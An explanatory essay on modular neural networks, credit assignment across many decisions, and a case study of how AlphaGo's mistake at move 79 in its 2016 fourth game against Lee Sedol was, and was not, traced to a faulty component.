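# Modular neural networks, human repair, and tracing errors across many decisions

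## Repair by parts, and blame for a result that took many decisions

A modular system consists of parts that each do a definable job and affect one another mainly through limited interfaces. A car is largely modular, so a mechanic can replace a dead alternator without touching the gearbox. Neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, are trained rather than assembled from designed parts, and it is less clear what someone repairing one would look for. Repair is harder still when the network acts many times before anyone sees a result. A Go program may play a hundred or more moves before losing a game, and a driving program that crashes has been adjusting the steering and brakes many times a second. Preventing a repeat requires finding both the decision that caused the failure and whatever inside the program produced that decision.

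### Neural networks and end-to-end training

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a threshold or a curve. The units stand in layers. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the answer, which might be the probability that a picture shows a dog or a score for each legal move in a game. Training changes the weights, and a large network has billions of them. A training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and computes the gradient: for every weight, how much the output would change if that weight moved slightly. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over a great many examples. The computer scientist Richard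 Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, writes the basic step as

Δw = α (z − P) ∇P

Here P is the network's prediction, z is the actual outcome, ∇P lists how sensitive the prediction is to each weight, and α is a small positive number that sets the step size. The same rule applies to a one-layer formula and a deep network, though ∇P is harder to calculate for the deep network. The standard method there is backpropagation, which works from the last layer back to the first.

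End-to-end training adjusts all of a system's weights together based on its final output, with no separately specified stages. A team building a driving program could instead train one network to mark pedestrians in camera images, check it against images that people have labelled, and pass its output to a separate planner. With end-to-end training, a single network would go from camera image to steering angle, and only the steering angle would have a right answer to check against. Nobody specifies what the middle layers should represent, so they compute whatever lowered the error, which may not match any concept people have a word for.

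### What makes a part a module

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon explained the value of parts with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Each builds watches of about 1,000 pieces and has to put his work down whenever the telephone rings. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable assemblies of ten pieces, joins ten of those into a larger assembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. If the chance of a call while either man is adding a piece is one in a hundred, Tempus loses about 100 pieces' worth of work per interruption and Hora loses about five. Tempus completes only about 44 of every million watches he starts, and Simon estimated that he needs about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora. The two designs are equally complex, and Hora's advantage comes entirely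 from the boundaries between assemblies, which stop the damage from spreading.

Simon calls a system with weak links between its parts "nearly decomposable", and his example is a building. The outside walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within a room have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ from one another. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature. Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. If a table of these rates lists the cubicles of each room side by side, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks is zero or below some small bound ε.

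In the short run, each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on the others only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. This makes a room a sensible unit for repair. A broken heater affects its own room first, and it affects neighbouring rooms only through that room's average temperature, whichever cubicle it stands in.

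Near-decomposability is a matter of degree, because someone has to decide how small ε must be. Simon thought that very few conceivable systems have the property but that many natural ones do, with exceptions such as an economy, where household consumption is strongly linked to most industries at once. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a later commentary, adds the difficulty of non-linear causation, which the 1962 paper left out. Neural networks are non-linear by construction, and in a non-linear system a small signal across a boundary can have a large effect on the other side.

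In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, David Parnas (1972) compared two designs for a small indexing program by how easily each could be changed later. The program takes lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The first design makes each processing step (input, rotation, sorting, output) a module. These modules all work directly on the same stored text, so changing how the characters are packed in memory means rewriting every module. In the second design, a single module stores the lines and the others get characters from it by calling a function, so the same change affects only that module. Parnas called this principle information hiding, in which each module hides a design decision from the others and its interface reveals as little as possible about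 its inner workings.

Parnas pointed out that both designs could assemble into exactly the same running program. The modules exist in the version that people read and edit. A network trained end to end has no separate version like this, because the weights that run are also the only thing to edit.

Together, Simon's and Parnas's accounts give a working definition of a module as a part of a system that does a definable job and affects the rest mainly through a limited interface. Parnas also quoted a 1970 textbook by Gauthier and Pont on why modules should make repair easier: errors "can be traced to specific system modules", which narrows the search. But dividing a system into modules helps little if the divisions are in the wrong places, and Parnas noted that the programs people most often cited as problem cases were already highly modularised.

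Current writing on machine learning keeps the substance of this. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, describes modules as strongly connected inside and weakly connected outside, each specialised and largely able to do its job alone, which helps to contain local failures. The same review gives a formal version, in which a model f is modular if

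f(x) = φ(m₁(x), m₂(x), …, m_M(x))

where each m is a module and φ combines their outputs. As a test this sets a low bar. Any function at all fits the formula if φ does most of the work, and Salatiello counts the stacked layers of an ordinary deep network as an inherently modular structure. A layer that takes in everything the previous layer puts out has no weak boundary in Simon's sense. Repair depends on the limited interface, and the formula does not require one.

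### Eight parts and one fault

A limited interface between parts can make a fault easier to find. Suppose a machine has eight parts in a row, each passing its output to the next. The final output is wrong, exactly one part is faulty, and a wrong signal stays wrong all the way down the row. A technician can read the signal between any two parts and knows what it should be. She first reads it after part four. If it is right, the fault is in parts five to eight, and she next reads the signal after part six. If it is wrong, the fault is in parts one to four, and she next reads it after part two. A third reading identifies the faulty part. Each reading halves the number of possible faulty parts, so a row of 1,000 would need at most ten readings.

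In Simon's more dramatic example, a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion tries on average to open it. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks faintly at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 500 tries on average. Like the technician's reading, the click lets the thief check one part without testing the whole.

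Now suppose all eight parts pass their own tests, and the machine fails only when two particular parts run together, perhaps because they overload a shared power supply. Any two parts could be the pair, so there are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 candidates. Testing one pair at a time could take 27 trials. The technician may need fewer if she runs parts in groups, but no scheme of yes-or-no trials can guarantee an answer in fewer than five, because four answers can distinguish only 16 possibilities. With 1,000 parts there are 499,500 pairs, and if the fault needs three parts at once there are more than 166 million combinations.

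The repair gets harder as well as the search. Neither member of the pair is defective on its own, so the technician has to choose which one to alter, and the altered part still has to work with the other six. An intervention is a deliberate change to one part, value or decision while the rest stays as it was. It is a local repair if it removes the fault without changing behaviour elsewhere. Local repair is difficult when components are entangled, meaning that the effect of changing one depends on the state of the others. In a badly entangled machine, the technician could know which component to change and still not know what the change would do.

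### Compositionality is a separate property

Predicting what a change will do requires compositionality, which modules alone do not provide. A system is compositional when what the whole does follows from what its parts do and how they are combined. Modularity and compositionality can each occur without the other, although many engineered systems have both and people often treat them as one property.

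A double pendulum is one pendulum hung from the end of another. The two rods meet at a single hinge, so anyone can unscrew the lower one and fit a heavier one. Each rod swinging alone keeps a regular rhythm that is easy to predict. When the joined pair is released from high up, however, nobody can predict its motion for long, because a difference in the starting angle too small to measure soon changes the entire motion. Although the lower rod is easy to replace, predicting where the pendulum will be a minute after the swap is close to impossible. The pendulum still follows the laws of mechanics, so the difficulty is practical. Simon meant this kind of difficulty when he wrote that, even given the parts and the laws of their interaction, it is "not a trivial matter to infer the properties of the whole".

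A credit-scoring formula that adds up a thousand weighted facts about an applicant is the opposite case. Because the score is a simple sum, the effect of changing any one weight is easy to work out. But there may be no group of terms with an identifiable function, and so no module to blame for a bad score.

Parnas's first indexing program is an intermediate case. Its modules are small and have well-defined interfaces, and a programmer could understand the task of each. But the tables that the output module reads make sense only to someone who knows how the other modules built them, and Parnas judged that the design could be understood only as a whole. Local repair draws on both modularity, which lets a person change one part alone, and compositionality, which lets that person predict how the changed part will affect everything else.

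### Credit and blame over many decisions

The cases so far involve a machine that produces one output and a search over its parts. A program that plays a game or drives a car produces a long series of outputs, and we may learn only at the end whether it succeeded. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described the problem this creates, which he called credit assignment, the name it still has. The problem is to work out how much each decision or component contributed to a result, good or bad. Minsky gave the example of a chess game won through a million decisions. He wrote that each decision could be given a millionth of the credit only if the decisions were independent enough of one another, and that machines whose decisions are that independent are weak at solving problems.

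Minsky's example of credit assignment going badly was Friedberg's experiment, in which a machine tried to learn to write very simple programs of 64 instructions. Whenever a program worked, the machine made each of its instructions more likely to appear again in the same place. It solved some extremely easy tasks, but took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky explained that the method credited single instructions, when credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that perform some function together. On this account, a program has to be divided into the right parts before credit can be assigned.

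In his 1984 doctoral thesis, Sutton divided credit assignment into two problems. Temporal credit assignment means working out which decision in a sequence mattered, and structural credit assignment means working out which component of the system produced that decision. Researchers still use this division. In *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, a thesis on learning by trial and reward, Tavakoli describes the structural problem as sharing out credit for an action's outcome among the "internal decisions" that could have helped produce it. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) illustrates the temporal problem with chess. No move earns anything until the game is over, when the program scores +1 if it has won, 0 if it has drawn and −1 if it has lost, and the last move alone can hardly account for the whole result.

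Finding the faulty component is harder when a result depends on many decisions, because any component could have failed at any decision. If a program makes 200 decisions in a game and each passes through eight components, there are 1,600 combinations of decision and component to suspect. If the loss came from two decisions that were each harmless alone, there are 19,900 possible pairs of decisions, even before considering the components.

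### A signal for training and a diagnosis for a person

Machine learning researchers have studied credit assignment mostly to train systems. Training requires a signal that gives the direction and size of the change to each weight. A person who has to fix a failure instead needs to know which step and which component were responsible. Identifying them is usually called failure attribution.

Sutton's 1988 paper illustrates the training signal with a forecaster who estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. The estimate is 50 per cent on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday. The older approach waits until Saturday and corrects every estimate against the actual weather. Sutton's temporal-difference method moves Monday's estimate towards Tuesday's as soon as Tuesday's is made, which raises the forecast for future days that resemble Monday.

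Learning from a later prediction can work better than learning from the final result, even when that result will soon be known. Sutton gives the example of a board game in which long experience has shown that a certain position loses nine times out of ten. A player reaches a new position, moves from it into the bad one, and happens to win. A method that uses only the final result rates the new position as good. The temporal-difference method compares the new position with the one that followed and rates it as bad, which is the better conclusion.

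The estimate in that example comes from a value function, which estimates the expected final result from a given situation. Like the click in Simon's safe, it gives feedback before the end. An engineer can also go through the estimates for a finished game to find the move where they drop, though this only helps if the estimates were right at the decisive move.

The usual training signal for the structural problem is the gradient. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) calls backpropagation, which computes a separate gradient value for every weight in the network, the canonical example of structural credit assignment. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes how a training program can also "unroll" a sequence, treating each time step as another layer, so that one calculation covers both the structural and temporal problems. Even so, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023),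 in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe linking actions to their long-term consequences as a longstanding challenge.

These numbers do not diagnose a failure. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in one weight while all the others stay fixed, and after a mistake it typically assigns a little blame to a huge number of weights. Training can use that because it takes millions of small steps, and later steps can cancel out errors in earlier ones. An engineer trying to explain one failure wants to know, for example, that the program misjudged an attack on move 61, that a particular component made the misjudgement, and that a certain change to it would have led to a different move. A system can have an excellent training signal, and even improve with further training after a failure, without anyone knowing what was wrong.

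### An argument in four premises

These ideas combine into an argument that many people find persuasive, about why deep networks are hard to correct and what would make them easier to correct:

1. People can repair a system with separable parts locally, by finding the faulty part and changing it alone.
2. Networks trained end to end lack such parts.
3. So when one of these networks fails after many decisions, nobody can trace the failure to a part.
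4. Building networks from interpretable parts restores both the tracing and the repair.

The first premise is the textbook claim that Parnas quoted, and the eight-part machine supports it. It depends on the boundaries falling in useful places and on faults occurring inside parts more often than between them. The second premise, about what training produces, is plausible because end-to-end training rewards only low error at the output and so does not directly favor weak boundaries. Researchers can test whether trained networks develop boundaries anyway.

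The third premise moves the argument from components to sequences of decisions. The inference marked by "so" depends on an unstated assumption that separable parts are necessary for tracing a failure, not just helpful. The argument also treats the question of which decision caused a failure as the same as the question of which part of the network made that decision. An engineer might find the losing move in a game without knowing which part of the network chose it.

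The fourth premise is constructive and concerns interpretable parts, meaning parts whose jobs a person can state and check. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) calls some form of modularity "a seeming prerequisite" for reading a network as a program with several steps. The parts would have to work independently enough for a person to study each in isolation, and each would have to carry out a distinct subtask that the person can understand. The premise goes further because it covers repair as well as understanding. A person might understand every part correctly and then find that changing one disrupts the others.

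A real failure can bear on all four premises if the record shows whether anyone found the deciding step, whether anyone found the component responsible for it, and whether a repair to that component lasted without causing damage elsewhere.

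## AlphaGo's lost game: finding one bad move among many

AlphaGo is a program built by the company DeepMind to play Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles. It won the first three games, which decided the match, but lost the fourth on 13 March. Anyone can replay that game move by move, and DeepMind's staff could also see the program's running estimate of its chances of winning.

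### Move 78 and the late drop

Lee played White. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's log of the match, records that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. At move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones, a move the commentators thought brilliant, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

During the game, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo "got confused on move 87". Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go* reports that he later corrected this to move 79. NPR (2016) quotes him explaining that the output of AlphaGo's value network, which estimates the chance of winning, was around 70 per cent at move 79 and "then dived on move 87". AlphaGo had played moves 81, 83 and 85 in between. Although Hassabis could see the program's estimates, he at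 first blamed the move where they dropped, eight moves after the mistake.

AlphaGo could have countered Lee's move. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that Redmond, a professional who commentated on the match, studied the game carefully and became convinced that move 78 "didn't actually work". In a players' forum thread, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, one contributor writes that a reply at L10, near the centre of the board, would probably have made the game much harder for Lee. If they are right, AlphaGo was still ahead after move 78 and lost its lead with its next move.

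### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo had named parts with separate jobs. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes them for the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and AlphaGo's policy network assigns a probability to every legal move in a board position. The value network rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win), so a 70 per cent chance of winning is 0.4. The rollout policy picks moves much more crudely, but it takes two millionths of a second per move, compared with three thousandths for the policy network, so it can quickly play a game out to the end.

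A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. Monte Carlo tree search explores a small selection of them, by running many simulations that start from the current position. At each step, a simulation follows the move a with the highest total of

Q + u, where the bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of times simulations have already tried it. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, AlphaGo evaluates that position in two ways and mixes the results:

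V = (1 − λ) v + λ z

where v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one fast rollout, and λ was 0.5. The search then adds V to the average for every move on the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that the simulations visited most.

The bonus u steers the search towards moves that the policy network rates as likely. If two moves have the same Q and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.0001, the search will visit the first about 3,000 times before it tries the second. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing move 78 at one in 10,000, so the program had probably explored it very little beforehand. AlphaGo also keeps the part of its tree that follows from the opponent's move, but a surprising move leaves little to reuse. This doesn't fully explain move 79, because AlphaGo could search from the new position once move 78 was played. According to Okun, reporting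 on a 2017 talk by AlphaGo's lead researcher David Silver, the version that played Lee looked about 50 moves deep and studied 100,000 moves a second.

### Why the estimate fell at the wrong move

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward, has standard terms for the contribution of a single move. The return from a move is the total reward that comes after it. Go has a single reward at the end, as Dean (2026) notes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, so all of one player's moves in a game have the same return z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The value function, written as a formula, is the average return from a position s when both players follow a policy p from there on:

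v(s) = E[z | s, p]

The advantage of a move compares it with what the policy would achieve on average from the same position:

A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s)

where q(s, a) is the average return after playing a and then following p. A bad move has a negative advantage. The temporal-difference error, the quantity behind Sutton's method, is the reward for a step plus the change in value across it:

δ_t = r_{t+1} + v(s_{t+1}) − v(s_t)

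In Go, the reward r is zero until the game ends, and each move leads to exactly one new position. So if the values are exact and always from the same player's side, δ for a move equals that move's advantage. Subtracting the value before move 79 from the value after it would then have exposed the mistake at once.

AlphaGo had only estimates. Write each estimate as v(s) + e(s), where e is the error. The change that an observer sees across a move is then

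δ_t + e(s_{t+1}) − e(s_t)

Suppose that AlphaGo's true winning chance was 70 per cent before move 79 and 30 per cent after it, and that the value network put both at 70. (Only the network's 70 per cent comes from the actual game.) The mistake lowers the true chance by 40 points, but the network's error grows by the same amount, so its estimate does not change. At move 87 the network evaluates the position correctly, and this correction lowers its estimate by 40 points even if every move since 79 was the best available.

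Errors of this kind shift blame between moves without reducing the total. Over a whole game, the changes in the estimate must add up to the final result minus the first estimate, so any blame not assigned to the bad move falls on other moves.

### The same result for every move

AlphaGo's training had to deal with this problem over a great many games. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions, and reached 57 per cent accuracy. At that stage every position came with its own right answer. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and a method called policy gradient changed its weights ρ after each game according to

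Δρ ∝ z_t · ∂log p_ρ(a_t | s_t) / ∂ρ

The derivative is the gradient of the log probability that the network plays move a_t in position s_t. After a win, z_t is +1 and the update makes the move more likely. After a loss, z_t is −1 and the update makes the move less likely. All of a player's moves in a game get the same z. AlphaGo made 90 moves in game 4, and this rule would have made all 90 less likely, including the ones that had built its lead. Silver described the rule similarly to Hurley (2025) in *Where does AlphaGo go now?*, saying that a loss "makes those things less likely", where "those things" are the kinds of things the program did in that game.

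The method works because the unfair blame averages out. A sound move turns up in both won and lost games, and over enough games the pushes in its favour outweigh the pushes against it. Silver and colleagues ran 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, in one day. The resulting network beat the one it had started from in more than 80 per cent of their games. It improved this much without any person or program identifying which move had lost any particular game. Developers who train language-model agents with one grade for a long task rely on the same averaging.

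In a second round of training, the team replaced z with z − v(s), the result minus the value network's estimate for the position. This reduces the noise, since a loss from a hopeless position then counts for little, and the paper reports a small gain in strength. But it would not have singled out move 79. While the estimated chance of winning was 70 per cent, or v(s) = 0.4, a loss would have given each move −1 − 0.4 = −1.4. Moves 79, 81, 83 and 85 would all have received about the same blame, as would any earlier moves AlphaGo made with a similar estimate.

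### How many games it takes to test one move

It's possible to measure the effect of a single move from results alone, by replaying the game many times from that point. Suppose one move keeps a player's winning chance at 50 per cent and another lowers it to 45. Someone who doesn't know this plays n games with each move and compares the fractions won. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical size from luck alone, is

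√(0.5 × 0.5 / n + 0.45 × 0.55 / n) ≈ √(0.5 / n)

A common rule is to take a difference seriously once it reaches two standard errors. For a difference of 0.05, that means 2√(0.5 / n) = 0.05, so the test takes about n = 800 games for each move, or 1,600 for the pair. If the true difference is 0.05, the observed difference will still fall short of the threshold about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes nearly twice as many games. Even at 1,600 games per pair, testing each of AlphaGo's 90 moves in game 4 against just one alternative would take 144,000 games. With an exact value function, one comparison per pair would be enough, because the function already averages over the luck of later moves.

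A Go program can play that many games, restarting from exactly the same position each time. But the games would measure how well each move does when AlphaGo plays both sides. If AlphaGo, playing white, did not find the moves Lee used to exploit the mistake, move 79 would look harmless after any number of games.

### Why the value network memorised its games

A learned value function avoids these replays by generalising from results in other positions, but it has to learn from the same scarce results. Silver and colleagues first trained the value network on complete games between strong human players, from a collection of 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games, or about 180 positions per game. Consecutive positions differ by a single stone, and all the positions in a game share the same final result. The network could therefore lower its training error by identifying the game a position came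 from and memorising who won, which doesn't help it evaluate positions in a new game.

The network's mean squared error shows this. This error is the average of (z − v)², which is zero for perfect predictions. It was 0.19 on the games used for training and 0.37 on games the network had not seen. The collection contained only 160,000 separate results, however many positions it held.

To fix this, the team generated over 30 million new games. For each game, a program chose a random point, played up to it with the policy network trained on human games, made one random legal move, and finished the game with the stronger network from self-play. Only the position just after the random move went into the training set, along with the game's result. The error was 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set, so the network was nearly as accurate on new positions as on those it had trained on.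 The new games came from self-play and the old ones from people, so these figures do not isolate the effect of using one position per game, although memorising a game is of little use when only one position from it appears in the training set.

This value network belonged to the program that beat Fan Hui. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the program that played Lee had larger networks. Its value network learned from fast games that the full AlphaGo system, including search, played against itself, and the team repeated this process several times. It was therefore more refined than the published network, but it still gave AlphaGo about a 70 per cent chance of winning after move 78.

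### What search adds in AlphaGo Zero

The same paper introduces AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and learned only from games against itself. It has a single network with weights θ that takes in a position and produces both a list of move probabilities p and a value v. Training adjusts θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared gap between the estimated value and the result of the game. The middle term is −Σ π_a log p_a, summed over all the moves a, where π is the list of probabilities that the tree search gives to the moves in that position, based on how often its simulations visited each one. This term is smallest when the network's probabilities, p, match those from the search. The last term discourages memorising by adding a small penalty for large weights, with c set to 0.0001.

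This gives the policy a separate training target for each decision. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1, and the search spends 960 of its 1,600 simulations on that move. Then π for the move is 0.6, and training pushes the network's probability from 0.1 towards 0.6, even if the program loses the game because of a blunder a hundred moves later. Under the older policy-gradient rule, a good move in a lost game would have received the same −1 as the blunder.

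The network can learn from search because it plays much better with search than without it. Silver and colleagues rated the network without search at 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about three games in four. With search it reached 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that had beaten Lee. An earlier and smaller AlphaGo Zero beat that version 100 games to none after three days of training.

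The search still relies on v to evaluate the positions it reaches. If v overrates a whole family of positions, the search will favor moves that lead into them, and the policy will learn to choose those moves. The correction has to come from z, when the program plays such positions out and loses.

AlphaGo Zero also had fewer separate parts than the program it replaced, with no rollouts and one network instead of two. The team trained separate and combined networks on the same games. Combining them made the move predictions slightly less accurate but raised playing strength by around 600 Elo points. The paper attributes this partly to faster computation but mainly to the network having to learn one representation for both tasks.

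### Which part failed

AlphaGo's division into parts should have made it easier to find which part caused the mistake at move 79. At least four faults were possible. The policy network may have given the right reply too low a probability, the value network may have misjudged the positions that followed, the rollouts may have played those positions badly, or the search may have been too shallow. These faults can also combine. A low probability does little harm if the search runs long enough to overcome it, but a wrong value can keep the search from returning to the right move.

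Hassabis said after the game, "We're not sure what happened yet," Inverse reports. The next morning, senior members of the DeepMind team were still going over the key points with Redmond, according to Garlock. The team looked for a programming error and did not find one. Years later Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on AlphaGo, told Hurley that the only bug was the ingenuity of Lee's move. The program had run as designed, so the fault lay in the trained networks or in the limits of the search.

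Outside experts suspected that AlphaGo's search was at fault. Slides from the University of Alberta (2016), shown the day before game 5, describe a position with many threats that work only when all of them are combined. The slides include the question of whether computers get lost in the resulting "combinatorial explosion". This resembles the machine whose parts all pass their own tests and fail only in combination, except that here the combinations are of threats on the board.

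The most specific account from inside DeepMind is a slide from a talk that Aja Huang, who had placed AlphaGo's stones on the board during the match, gave at Leiden University on 29 June 2016, more than three months after the game. Notes on the talk survive in the forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*. The user who started the thread, wineandgolover, was not at the talk, and another member wrote the notes from a video. According to the notes, the slide listed two possible causes, each with a question mark. One was a horizon effect, with the answer too deep in the tree for the search to reach. The other was a weakness of the value network, with too few similar positions in its training set. The slide also stated that the latest version had fixed the problem anyway. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo* gives a different version of Huang's explanation, in which the policy network failed to guide the program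 to the right continuation. That version may be garbled, because it also has the value network judging how likely move 78 was, which is the policy network's job.

The team had the means to settle the matter. In their 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues removed parts of the program one at a time to measure how much each contributed to its strength. The full program on one machine rated 2,890 Elo. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, 2,177 without rollouts and 2,077 without the policy network. The team could have run similar tests on the position after move 78. For instance, they could have put the newer value network into the old program to see whether its reply changed, done the same with the policy network, and then given the old program ten times as long to search. None of the accounts of the loss mentions a test like this.

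The repair did not depend on the answer. According to the forum notes, the newer AlphaGo played correctly after move 78, and their writer had the impression that DeepMind had mostly just trained it more. Okun reports that by May 2017 the team had trained both networks afresh on games that earlier versions had played against themselves. Silver gave the fullest explanation in Communications of the ACM's interview *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, when asked about AlphaGo's "delusions", persistent holes in its evaluation that led to mistakes. His team had collected 100 positions that showed these delusions, and AlphaZero, a later program that learned from the rules alone, got all 100 right. Asked whether this had needed any specific additional training, Silver credited the ordinary learning process. When the team restarted training from new random weights, the program corrected the same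 delusions in roughly the same order.

This is good evidence that more self-play removes such errors, though Silver did not say whether the position from game 4 was among the hundred. Retraining changed the weights throughout the networks, so it was not a local repair. Okun reports that the version of May 2017 could give the version that played Lee a three-stone head start. DeepMind wanted a program that was better at everything, so it had no reason to limit the change to one kind of position. A team that needed to keep all other behaviour unchanged could not have used this method.

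### Reviewing the game with a stronger engine

Players now look for mistakes in old games by running them through a modern engine. The engine searches every position in the record and compares its estimate after the move played with its estimate after the move it rates best. A large gap marks a mistake. Players usually use KataGo, a free program that works broadly like AlphaGo Zero. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review of game 4 by a company that sells such analysis, found that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after move 78. This agrees with Redmond's judgement from the day after the game.

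In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used the same engine, KataGo, to evaluate professional games from 1980 to 2026. They found that human players in balanced positions made more errors as fights accumulated through the late middle of the game. Because an engine's evaluation is only an estimate, they checked KataGo's predictions of who would end up controlling each point against those of a second engine, Leela Zero.

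KataGo's evaluations are credible because it is far stronger than any human player. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's leading professional, became the first player to beat it in an official game, and he had a two-stone handicap, as 천 (2026) reports in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. KataGo's errors are also likely to differ from those of the AlphaGo that played Lee. AlphaGo's own estimate could not show that move 79 was a mistake, because the network that produced the estimate had the same blind spot as the program that chose the move. A different engine can show the mistake if it does not share that blind spot. KataGo has a blind spot of its own, for groups of stones that form a ring.

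The engine's evaluation also depends on who is assumed to play the rest of the game. With perfect play on both sides, every position is either won or lost, and a move is a mistake only if it turns a win into a loss. KataGo's percentages instead assume that KataGo plays the remaining moves. The 2016 AlphaGo might have struggled to hold a lead that is comfortable for KataGo, so replying at L10 might only have postponed its loss.

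Even a perfect engine would not identify the faulty component, because it works from the record of the game. That record would be the same whether the policy network had overlooked L10, the value network had misjudged what came after it, or the search had stopped too soon. To tell these apart, someone would need the 2016 program with its weights, and would have to change one part at a time and check whether move 79 changed.

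## Learning methods that correct one decision and leave the others alone

AlphaGo's policy-gradient training relied on a huge number of games to average out unfair blame. A program that has to change one behavior after a few bad results doesn't have enough data for that. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) identifies which training methods could in principle correct one decision and leave the others alone.

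### The burrito shop

Their example is a taqueria where Colette heats the tortillas, Remy adds the meat and Alfredo wraps the burritos in foil. One day the meat is bad, and customers fall ill and leave angry reviews. Remy should switch to another filling, such as tofu, but Colette and Alfredo should carry on as before because the shop's quesadillas also depend on their skills.

Suppose a program runs the shop in that order. For each choice, it keeps an action value, its estimate of the final review if it makes that choice and chooses well afterwards. After many good reviews, worth 1 each, the values of heating the tortilla, adding vegetables and adding meat are all 1. Tofu, which the program has rarely tried, has a value of 0.6. Leaving the tortilla cold and leaving out the vegetables each have a value of 0.2. Then the meat goes bad, and the next review is worth 0.

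A single-step temporal-difference method corrects each value using only the reward for that step and the best value at the next one. Heating the tortilla earns no immediate reward and leads to a step whose best value is 1, so its error is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Adding the vegetables also has an error of 0. Adding meat leads straight to the review, so its error is 0 − 1 = −1. If the program moves each value by half its error, meat drops to 0.5, the other two values stay the same, and the next burrito gets tofu.

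Suppose a policy-gradient method runs the shop, choosing each usual action with probability 0.9 and a single alternative with probability 0.1. It keeps a score for every action and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, which divides each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. If a bad review counts as −1, the push on each chosen action's score is −1 × (1 − 0.9) = −0.1. The table also includes a value method that compares every estimate with the final review.

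| Decision | Single-step error | Error against final review | Policy-gradient push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat tortilla | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Add vegetables | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Add meat | −1 | −1 | −0.1 |

With a step size of 1, the policy-gradient method lowers all three probabilities from 0.9 to about 0.88. The policy still adds bad meat most of the time and is now slightly more likely to serve a cold tortilla.

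The single-step method soon changes the earlier values too. When the second burrito gets tofu and a good review, the value of tofu rises from 0.6 to 0.8. But the best value after the vegetables was only 0.6 when the program made that burrito, so the vegetables have an error of −0.4 and their value falls from 1 to 0.8. The value of heating falls slightly on the third burrito. Both values recover as tofu approaches 1, and both stay well above the 0.2 of their alternatives, so the program never stops heating tortillas.

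### Independent learning signals

Chang and colleagues require the learning signals for different decisions to be independent, given everything known before the update. For example, knowing how the program is about to correct its decision about the meat should give no extra help in working out how it is about to correct its decision about the tortilla.

The exact version measures information by the length of computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity K(y) of some data y is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Two pieces of data share information if one program can produce both more briefly than two separate programs could:

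I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

Two copies of a long random string share almost everything, because a program can store the string once and print it twice. Let δ_t be the learning signal for the decision at step t, **x** the record of what happened (states, action values or probabilities, choices and rewards), and **f** the functions that made the decisions. The criterion is

I(δ₁, …, δ_T | **x**, **f**) = 0, up to a constant

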